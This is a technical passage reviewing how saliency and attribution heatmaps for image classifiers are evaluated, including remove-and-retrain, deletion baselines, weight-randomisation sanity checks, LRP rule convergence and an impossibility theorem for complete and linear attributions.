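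Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how serious this is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, chosen at random, with the mean colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. So the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and most of the original drop occurred because the first network hadn't been trained on such images.

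Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a heatmap for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour, and trained five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset. The more accuracy the new networks lose, the more useful information was in the pixels the heatmaps ranked highest. For comparison, they also removed pixels in random order and in the order given by a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the classifier.

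A small artificial task shows why retraining helps. Each example had 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about the answer. Hooker and colleagues ranked the useless numbers first and removed numbers in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the numbers and began removing the informative ones.

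On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, all popular methods, did worse than random order at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, did no better than random. Only two variants clearly beat random order: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. The experiment covered 18 methods but not LRP, and Hooker and colleagues warn against extending the results to methods they did not test.

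A weakness of ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of new networks, not of the one the heatmaps explain. For the classifier that recognises dogs by the grass they stand on, a faithful heatmap ranks the grass as most important, so ROAR removes the grass from every photograph. The new network learns to recognise the dogs instead, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the faithful heatmap a poor score.

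Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can hide a drop in accuracy. They recommend testing many levels of removal, since accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. This reveals redundancy in the data, but not which copy the original classifier used.

### Filling the holes less conspicuously

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, also found that the holes left by removed pixels can reveal the correct answer. For example, if a classifier identifies whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, a good heatmap marks the object, and removing it leaves a grey hole on the same side. A retrained network can use the hole's position to answer correctly, so its accuracy stays high and the test wrongly rates the heatmap as poor.

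They express this with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reveals about B. If C is the class, M the pattern of holes and x′ the image after filling, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the holes. The third can cancel the second, but it shrinks to zero if the holes can be located from the filled image, which is easy when they are filled with uniform grey.

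The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the hole patterns alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

They therefore proposed ROAD, for "remove and debias", which fills each hole so that it blends in. Every missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise to hide the regularity of the filled-in values.

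To test the new filling, they checked whether removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first ranked eight heatmap methods the same way. With a fixed colour as the filling, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, because rankings with and without it now correlated at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. Skipping it cut the time for testing one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

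Changing how removed pixels were filled changed the methods' rankings. When the most relevant pixels were removed first and replaced with a fixed colour, the SmoothGrad version ranked last among four versions of integrated gradients. With the new filling, it ranked first whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first, and the squared and variance versions, which had done very well under ROAR, ranked in the bottom two. The images were much smaller than those Hooker and colleagues used, so this doesn't directly refute their results, but it does weaken the case for the squared and variance versions.

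Agreement between two orders does not prove correctness either, since both can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports one such bias. Processing finished heatmaps without using the classifier or the data often improved their ROAR scores, even though this cannot add information about the classifier. The scores tended to rise with the blurriness of the removed area, and ROAD showed the same pattern. A method can therefore rank higher merely by producing smoother maps.

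Another solution is to train the original model on inputs with parts missing, so that inputs with gaps resemble its training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this with text in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* and argue that removal tests are valid only for models trained this way. This is a sound solution when building a new model, but it doesn't help explain an existing one.

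### Choosing a baseline

Without retraining, deletion scores depend heavily on the baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) computed these scores for more than 15 heatmap methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using several kinds of baseline: single colours, added noise, shuffled or averaged patches, and images with some frequencies removed. The ranking of the methods changed substantially from one baseline to another, so a researcher could pick a baseline that favours a particular method.

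This happens even with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one pixel has the value 8 and the weight 1, and another has the value 2 and the weight 3, so they contribute 8 and 6. Setting a pixel to zero removes its whole contribution, so the first pixel matters more. If we instead add the same amount of noise to each pixel, the output changes in proportion to the weight, so the second matters more.

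Picard and colleagues prove the general result for linear models. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all get the best possible deletion score with a zero baseline, while gradient saliency and SmoothGrad get it with added noise. The basic rule of LRP also benefits from a zero baseline, because it matches gradient times input on a linear model.

Insertion rankings varied much less, but Picard and colleagues still argue for preferring deletion. They measured how unusual each altered image was for the network by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's feature space. About 80% of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, because insertion starts from an image that contains only the baseline. Deletion starts from the real photograph and gets most of its score from images that are still fairly normal. The stability of insertion rankings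 may therefore reflect how the network handles unusual images more than anything about the heatmaps.

A good baseline would remove information while keeping the image normal, and none of the existing ones did both. Baselines that removed information more thoroughly produced stranger images. Even an image made entirely of the baseline was rarely neutral, since the network often assigned it confidently to some class.

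Filling the removed region with realistic content doesn't solve this. If a classifier identifies huskies by the snow behind them, a generator asked to fill in the snow will produce more snow, so the evidence remains in the image. Picard and colleagues instead searched for an image that brings the inputs of the network's last layer to zero. This offered a better compromise than existing baselines, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the best image and must be repeated for each network.

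In medicine, Poolpol and colleagues tried four ways of removing patches from the breast MRI scans described earlier. Three filled the patch with a fixed brightness. The fourth, attention masking, makes a vision transformer ignore the patch altogether, so nothing has to take its place. The table shows the classifier's average confidence during deletion, where lower is better:

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout |
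|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Gradient attention rollout uses gradients to make attention rollout's map specific to a class. The scores of the two methods barely change between rows, but the score for random order changes a lot. Black patches were darker than anything in the test scans, and placing them anywhere did so much harm that a good map had almost no advantage over chance. Someone who tested only with black patches would conclude that the heatmaps were worthless. Attention masking is the most convincing of the four removal methods, but it works only on transformers.

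Poolpol and colleagues also found that comparing class-specific maps directly with plain attention maps is unfair, because part of Grad-CAM's lead came from using class information. Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.336, better than the 0.407 of the last layer's attention map, but it worsened to 0.475 when they averaged its maps over all classes.

### High scores by another route

A test score can also mislead when researchers optimize a method for it directly. Møller and colleagues train a network to produce heatmaps with the best possible insertion and deletion curves, and report that these heatmaps also do well on other measures. Zhang and McMillan do something similar in order to find out what could go wrong.

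Their method adjusts a nested series of masks, which keep between 10% and 90% of the image, to make the class score as high as possible at every size. The heatmap is the average of the masks. On ImageNet, the method reached insertion scores of 0.729 with VGG16 and 0.849 with ResNet-50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best established methods, but its heatmaps were fragmented and noisy.

Zhang and McMillan then ran the search on a black picture. In every network they tried, it still produced patterns that made the classifier report the requested class for at least 92.8% of the classes. A black picture contains no evidence for any class, so the search must have created that evidence itself.

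They also checked whether the classifier reached its answer in the usual way. For each original photograph, they switched off channels in the last block of filters, always choosing the one whose loss hurt most, until the probability of the class had fallen by half. These channels had supported the original prediction. Then they repeated the insertion test with the same channels off and calculated

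ρ = insertion score with the channels off / normal insertion score

For the established methods in the main comparison, ρ was between about 0.36 and 0.46, so switching off the channels removed most of the score. For the optimised heatmaps, ρ was 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.82 on ResNet-50. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed the score for any method. With the optimised heatmaps, the restored pixels were therefore producing the right class through features that had contributed little to the original prediction.

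On ImageNet, the optimised heatmaps did worse on deletion than every established method, so an ordinary deletion test would have raised suspicion. Zhang and McMillan's remedy blocks any search step that would push a neuron further from its value on the original photograph. In its strictest form, this reduced ρ to 0.36 on VGG16 and 0.42 on ResNet-50, and insertion scores still beat those of the established methods.

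The check also has limits. Switching off channels can put the network in an unnatural state, just as grey squares make a photograph unnatural. On a vision transformer, where the researchers hid image patches instead of channels, the ratio was 0.47 for AttnLRP and 0.45 for the optimised heatmaps, too close to distinguish them. The test with the black picture still exposed the optimised heatmaps on this model.

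### Why the scores disagree

Some of the disagreement would remain even with a perfect baseline. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight criteria, including AOPC and the insertion score, in a common form. Each criterion is defined by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. ROAR does not fit this form because it changes the model as well as the input.

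They argue that the criteria differ because a heatmap does not specify what a bright region means. It could mean that the prediction depends on the region, which deletion tests, or that the region is enough to produce the prediction, which insertion tests. Suppose a scan shows two lesions and the classifier reports disease if it finds either one. A heatmap that marks only the first lesion should do very well on insertion, because restoring that lesion brings back the diagnosis at once, and badly on deletion, because the second lesion is still there.

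Something like this may have happened in *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026), which tested Grad-CAM on a classifier of diseased radish, potato and pointed gourd plants, using 200 photographs and a blurred baseline. Grad-CAM beat the random control on insertion (0.932 against 0.902) but did worse than random on deletion (0.356 against 0.225). Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the evidence is spread across it, so removing one region leaves much of it in place. They conclude that insertion is the more informative test for such images.

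The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and a random control at 0.902 leaves little room for any heatmap to do better. The baseline may also have affected the result. In a separate experiment, the classifier stayed above 90% accuracy under all but the strongest blur, but fell to 67% under moderate noise. Replacing random pixels with blurred ones scatters small disturbances across the leaf, which may act more like noise than blur and so do more harm than one smooth patch.

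LRP's ranking also depends on the choice of score. On the vision transformer that Zhang and McMillan tested, AttnLRP had by far the best deletion score, 0.061, with the next best at 0.165. Its insertion score of 0.518 was behind three of the five other methods, not counting the unrestricted search. AttnLRP was very good at finding pixels the prediction needed, but only average at finding a set of pixels that was enough for the prediction.

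Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on what the explanation is for. An auditor who suspects that a classifier depends on a hospital's logo needs a deletion test. An engineer who wants to send only the highlighted part of an image to a second system needs an insertion test. Their own case is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, where the law and its purposes settle only some of the choices.

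They leave open whether the baseline is part of the question or a source of measurement error. In the MRI study it looks like error, because no doctor or auditor needs to know how the classifier reacts to a patch darker than any real scan.

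## Randomising the weights to test a heatmap

Another way to test a heatmap is to erase what the classifier has learned, rather than alter the image as removal tests do. If the heatmap reflects that learning, it should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the output layer down until the whole network is random. After each step, the researchers compute a new heatmap for the same image and compare it with the original. In a variant, they randomise only one layer and keep the others as trained, to find out which layers the heatmap depends on.

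In the second test, the researchers shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 may be labelled 7. They train a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of these labels, which it can do only by memorising them. On new images it does no better than guessing. The researchers then compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If heatmaps for CT scans stayed the same after a network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they could not explain anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

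Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. They ran both tests on two small networks, one of them convolutional, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They used four measures of similarity:

- the rank correlation of the two maps, with signs
- the rank correlation of their absolute values
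- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares the averages, spreads and covariance of matching patches
- the correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients, which describe the direction of edges in each part of a picture

Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Its maps did not change however much of the network was randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by a Grad-CAM map, gave equally unchanged results. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

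Part of the result for guided backpropagation came from a bug that kept the maps identical even after the early layers were randomised, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* (2020). In their runs, the maps still stayed the same when only the last layer was random, so the method fails the test for the later layers but not for the whole network.

### Signed and absolute maps

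Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their heatmaps for a photograph of a junco still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The rank correlation between the heatmaps from before and after randomisation also stayed high when it was computed on absolute values. When the signs were kept, it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

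*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) explained most of this gap. It was a reply to an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018), which had found correlations of nearly 1 for integrated gradients on MNIST. About 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each of them exactly zero, whatever the network. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation between two maps. If half of the entries are zero in both maps, the correlation exceeds 0.8 even when the other entries are random positive numbers.

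When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute values fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomised. It fell no further because integrated gradients multiplies an average gradient by the pixel's brightness. Two maps made from unrelated random gradients still share that brightness, and their correlation was 0.424. When the signs were kept, even the original measure fell to zero.

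So integrated gradients does depend on the learned weights, but taking absolute values hides most of that dependence in the map. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy. In their later paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported results with and without absolute values, and stressed that an analyst could easily mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a real explanation.

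### Why an untrained network outlines objects

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier or training data. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled some heatmaps, especially those from guided backpropagation. In a photograph of a dog, the detected edges outline the dog, so they seem to explain why a classifier answered "dog".

A network with random weights can produce the same effect. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and an untrained filter has weights 1, −2 and 0.5. The filter's sum is 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5 in the dark stretch and −2.5 in the bright stretch, so the ReLU outputs zero in both. Centred on the last dark pixel, the sum is 1 − 2 + 2.5 = 1.5, so the ReLU outputs 1.5. One pixel further, the sum is 1 − 10 + 2.5 = −6.5, and the ReLU outputs zero again. If the network's output is the sum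 of all the ReLU outputs, the gradient is 1, −2 and 0.5 at the three pixels around the edge and zero everywhere else.

All the ReLUs within a uniform area are in the same state, so its pixels get the same gradient, while an edge changes which ReLUs are on. Adebayo and colleagues derived this for one convolutional layer and only suggested that something similar may hold for deeper networks.

Researchers still find such maps with this test. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease classifiers, applied it to 40 images from four apple classes. After the output layer was randomised, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation rose to 0.81 when the next block was also randomised, and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only after earlier blocks were randomised too. The study concludes that low-level image structure determines much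 of the SmoothGrad map, and therefore treats the method's better score for pointing at lesions with caution.

### LRP under the same test

Adebayo and colleagues did not run their tests on LRP and noted only that LRP's epsilon rule approximates gradient times input. Sixt and colleagues tested several LRP rules, along with deep Taylor decomposition, guided backpropagation, deconvolution and other methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules. They ran three experiments on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, using 200 images.

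The first experiment randomised the weights from the top layer down. The second left the network intact and compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen one. In both experiments, one group of methods, which included the z-plus rule, produced nearly identical maps, with an SSIM close to 1. In the first experiment, this held even when convolutional layers were random. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On VGG-16, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked the same for a photograph of both animals.

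In the third experiment, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers, passed them down to the lower layers, and repeated this with different random numbers. They measured the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 if both have the same pattern and differ only in scale. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for all methods except LRP's basic rule and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the image with a reference image. The alpha-beta rule with α = 5 and β = −4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. On the six-layer network, the median similarity for z-plus was above 0.999999, so this convergence does not require a very deep network.

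### How the top of the network drops out

At each layer, the z-plus rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix, a table of the fractions of its relevance that each neuron passes down. These fractions are never negative, and multiplying many such matrices together removes most of the information about where the relevance started.

Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second. The second passes on 0.4 and 0.6. Written with one column for each upper neuron, the matrix is

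A = [0.7  0.4; 0.3  0.6]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Now let the relevance start entirely at one of the two top neurons, perhaps one that supports "cat" and one that supports "dog". The table shows how it is split between the two neurons at the bottom:

| Layers passed | Start at the cat neuron | Start at the dog neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 and 0.300 | 0.400 and 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610 and 0.390 | 0.520 and 0.480 |
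| 3 | 0.583 and 0.417 | 0.556 and 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572 and 0.428 | 0.570 and 0.430 |

Each layer reduces the difference between the two columns to 30% of what it was. After five layers, the maps for cat and dog differ by only 0.002.

In the limit, both columns become 4/7 and 3/7. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of a single column has rank one. It can be written as C = cγᵀ, where c is that column and γ lists the multiples. For any relevance v that arrives from above,

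Cv = c(γᵀv)

and γᵀv is a single number. The top of the network can therefore change the size or the overall sign of the result, but its pattern is always c. Software usually rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which removes the size as well.

Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit that meets mild conditions. Non-negative mixtures of columns lie between the original columns, so the columns' directions converge as more matrices are multiplied. Real networks have finitely many layers, and convolutions slow this convergence because each filter mixes only neighbouring positions. In ResNet-50, however, the last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to mix almost all positions.

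The pattern c still depends on the image and the lower layers, so a z-plus map contains some information about the network, but very little about the layers that turn detected features into a class.

### Rules and methods that escape

Negative fractions can prevent the collapse. Suppose the first neuron passes on 0.5 and 0.5, and the second 1.5 and −0.5. Each pair adds up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same. Multiplying this matrix by itself gives

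[0.5  1.5; 0.5  −0.5]² = [1  0; 0  1]

After two layers, relevance that started at either neuron is back at that neuron, so no information about the starting point is lost.

However, negative fractions don't always prevent convergence. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = −1 has them and still converged in all the networks tested. Larger values weakened the convergence but made the maps noisy.

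The basic rule does not converge in this way because it equals gradient times input on ReLU networks, and the gradient does not converge. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients avoid the problem for the same reason. Grad-CAM avoids it by using the last convolutional layer directly, and occlusion avoids it by altering only the input. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason. Its extra ReLU means that the backward pass is no longer a product of matrices.

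Composite LRP, which switches to the alpha-beta rule below the top layers, only partly solved the problem. On VGG-16, randomising the top layers' weights changed how strongly whole areas of the map lit up but hardly changed the details within them. On ResNet-50, the maps still converged across the whole image. These results qualify the earlier finding that composites separate classes better. A composite map may show which of two animals supports the class, but it is poor evidence about which of that animal's features support it.

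Sixt and colleagues suggest that so few people had noticed the problem because most test photographs contain a single object, and because it is easy to blame the network when a map looks wrong.

### The same weakness in newer rules

Gibaru and Nyiri's November 2026 experiments show that the weakness extends beyond z-plus. When they compared VGG-16's maps for its top two classes on the same 50 photographs, the basic rule's ranking of the pixels changed and z-plus's did not. Four other rules matched z-plus, each with a rank correlation of 1.00 to two decimals: the corrected alpha-beta rule, a version whose α varies with each neuron's activity, and two new rules that balance the relevance across the whole network at once.

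Gibaru and Nyiri explain that in z-plus and these four rules, the class affects the heatmap only through the output layer, and the layers below use the same proportions for every class. In the basic rule, the class also affects the heatmap through the gradient at every layer.

Some agreement is reasonable, since the runner-up may be a similar object with much of the same evidence. But the basic rule's heatmaps differed on the same photographs, and a correlation of 1.00 means the heatmaps were almost identical. The comparison ignored signs, which could also hide differences, as it did with integrated gradients. That can hardly explain the result here, because z-plus and two of the other four rules produced no negative relevance.

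### The images may be too easy

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the randomisation test because of the task it is tested on. MNIST images contain nothing but a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same. The two maps would then be similar even if the method worked perfectly.

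They therefore built tasks in which a correct map should differ from a random one. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell damaged pictures from intact ones. In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In the third, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. A network fine-tuned for this task reached about 77%.

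On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. On the second and third, it highlighted the relevant object, as gradient saliency did. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer either method over the other, and that it may be too easy to pass to be very useful.

Their evidence is a set of example maps, which they judged by eye. It shows that guided backpropagation depends on the network in some way, but it does not contradict the finding about later layers. The networks they compared could differ in every layer, so differences in the earlier layers may have changed the maps. A network trained to name shapes will probably learn different early filters from one trained to name digits.

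### Randomising from the top leaves a lot in place

A second criticism concerns the procedure. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that randomisation ranks methods very differently from removal tests. They compared both kinds of test on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. The removal test replaced the highest-ranked patches with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did clearly better than gradient saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients on the removal test, but worse under randomisation. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP and so had a stake in the answer, but their arguments can be checked independently.

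They give three reasons why even a faithful map should keep some of its pattern:

1. If the lower layers don't respond to a region, such as the smooth surface of a lake, nothing above them can respond to it either. The region stays irrelevant whatever the top weights are.
2. Some networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The map barely changed, and neither did much of what it was meant to explain.
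3. Strong activations tend to stay influential. If one neuron's output is ten times another's and random weights make its contribution positive, the weaker neuron contributes more only about 3% of the time.

The similarity measure adds another problem, because noise gets excellent scores. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + c) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two matching patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and c is a small constant. If both variances are 1, a covariance of 0.5 gives a factor of about 0.5. For two patches of unrelated noise the covariance is zero, so the factor is almost zero, which counts as an excellent result. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so methods based on them have an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

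Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanations. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes the explanations, not to rank the methods that pass.

These arguments are convincing about intermediate scores. An SSIM of 0.6 may be better than 0.4 if the network has kept part of its behaviour. But the arguments don't justify a method whose maps stay practically identical for different classes, because that comparison uses a fully trained network.

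Later work has followed this more cautious use. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) presents the test as a complementary diagnostic. It found that SplitLRP, a new LRP variant, had low sensitivity to randomising the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the maps from before and after.

Others have tried to repair the measurement. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two changes. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other drops the similarity measure and asks how much more complex the map becomes when the network is random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which applies the second version to satellite and aerial images, gives it as

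(complexity with random weights − original complexity) / original complexity

A rise from 4 to 5 gives a score of 0.25. Pure noise should score badly on this version because it is already complex before the weights are randomised. But the score only shows that a map became more disordered, so it would not detect a change from one orderly map to another.

### What a result means

If randomising a layer's weights changes the class scores a lot but leaves a method's maps the same, the maps contain no usable information about those weights, and a developer can't use them to debug that layer. With the z-plus rule, this happens for the layers that separate one class from another, so a developer can't use its maps to find out why the network classified an image as a husky and not a shih-tzu.

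The same map may still show the regions that the lower layers respond to. Sixt and colleagues suggest that such a map may be good enough for brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, since local features already predict the disease and the scans contain no competing evidence.

Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. Sarpong and Commey call both tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, gradient times input passes, and it would still pass if red and blue were swapped in every map, before and after randomisation. The rank correlation between the maps would stay exactly the same, even though the altered method would present all the evidence for the class as evidence against it.

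## A theorem on what attributions cannot reveal

A method that passes the randomisation test produces heatmaps that depend on the network's weights. It can still produce the same heatmap for two networks that react to a pixel in opposite ways, and a model with a single input is enough to show this.

Let the input t be the brightness of one pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The pixel is white, so t = 1, and the baseline is black. Compare the models

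f(t) = t and g(t) = 3t − 2t²

Both outputs rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. A complete method's attributions must sum to that difference, and there is only one pixel, so every complete method gives it an attribution of 1 in both models. But at t = 1, f has a slope of 1, while g has passed its peak and has a slope of −1. Darkening the pixel to 0.9 lowers f to 0.9 and raises g to 1.08. The attribution is the same in both models, so it doesn't show whether darkening the pixel will lower or raise the output.

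Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear.

### Completeness and linearity

Write Φⱼ(f) for the attribution of feature j, such as a pixel, when the model is f and the input is x. With a single baseline x′, completeness means

Σⱼ Φⱼ(f) = f(x) − f(x′)

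Bilodeau and colleagues also allow a distribution of baselines, and then the average output over the baselines replaces f(x′). Conservation in LRP is similar, but LRP divides up f(x) itself, so the two properties coincide only if the output for the baseline is zero.

Linearity, as Sundararajan and colleagues define it, requires the attributions for a·f₁ + b·f₂ to be a times the attributions for f₁ plus b times those for f₂. The theorem uses a narrower condition. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then feature j must get the same attribution in f as in fⱼ alone.

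For such sums, the two properties leave a method no freedom. Linearity reduces the problem to fⱼ, which has only one feature, and completeness then fixes the answer:

Φⱼ(f) = fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ)

Complete and linear methods can still give different attributions when features interact, as integrated gradients and the Shapley value do for min(x₁, x₂). This doesn't affect the proof, which needs only sums of single-feature functions.

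Integrated gradients is complete and linear. Its formula is

Φⱼ(f) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For g, this is the integral of 3 − 4α from 0 to 1, which is 3 − 2 = 1. The slope falls from 3 at the black end of the path to −1 at the white end, but the average does not show this change of sign.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), probably the most widely used attribution method for tabular data, applies the Shapley value to a model's features and is also complete and linear. With one feature, there is only one order for switching features on, and the change in g is again 1.

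### Reading a heatmap as a statistical test

To say what "cannot reveal" means, Bilodeau and colleagues fix a question about the model's behaviour near x. Feature j may move by up to δ in either direction while the other features stay where they are. They study two questions:

- **Recourse:** does the output rise or fall as the feature increases? A loan applicant might ask this about income.
- **Spurious features:** does the output vary with the feature at all? A developer might ask this about a watermark.

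One of the two possible answers becomes the null hypothesis and the other the alternative. A test h takes the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers describe how good the test is across a whole class of models:

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(Φ(f)) among models for which the null hypothesis is true

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(Φ(f)) among models for which it is false

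A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the heatmap and rejects with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no test based on a complete and linear method can beat this if the class of models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

ReLU networks can represent such functions, so the condition is easy to meet.

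To prove the theorem for the two one-pixel models f and g, let the null hypothesis be that the output is rising. Both models have the attribution 1, so any test based on the attribution rejects with the same probability p for both. The test is therefore correct for f with probability 1 − p and for g with probability p. Adding more models to the class cannot improve the worst case.

The general proof builds such pairs on demand. In a sum of one-feature functions, the attribution depends only on the value of fⱼ at the input and at the baseline. So one can choose any behaviour within δ of the input and then bend the function further away until the attribution takes any value one likes. A few ReLUs are enough:

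| Model of one pixel | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3t − 2t² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 ReLU(t) − 2 ReLU(t − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 ReLU(t) − 4 ReLU(t − 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 (constant) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model with a slope of 0 and an attribution of 1, the pixel gets full credit, although a small change in its brightness doesn't affect the output. In the model with a slope of −2, the pixel gets no credit, although the output falls twice as fast as the brightness rises. The rest of the heatmap doesn't help determine the slope, because the functions for all the other pixels, and so their attributions, can be identical in every row.

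The construction needs a gap between the neighbourhood of the input and the baseline. A user could close this gap by choosing a baseline very close to the image, and the attribution would then follow the local slope. But the baseline would no longer serve its purpose, which is to compare the image with one in which "nothing is there".

### The same result in trained networks

Training might never produce functions this awkward, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks. They repeatedly trained networks to high accuracy, computed SHAP and integrated gradients for various features, and compared the attributions with the true answers. They used a wine-quality dataset for recourse and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 for spurious features.

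Sensitivity and specificity were close to those of random guessing. Some tests were right more than half the time, but a guess can be too when one answer is more common. If the output is flat in 80% of the features, always answering "flat" is right 80% of the time. The attributions gave no advantage over guesses of this kind.

These results matter more for practice than the theorem does because they concern networks that nobody designed to produce misleading heatmaps. But they only cover small changes to one feature, and a map that fails to show how the network responds to such changes could still do well on a removal test.

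### Asking the model directly

A question this exact can be answered more simply by changing the feature and running the model again. Evaluating both one-pixel models at t = 0.9 tells f and g apart.

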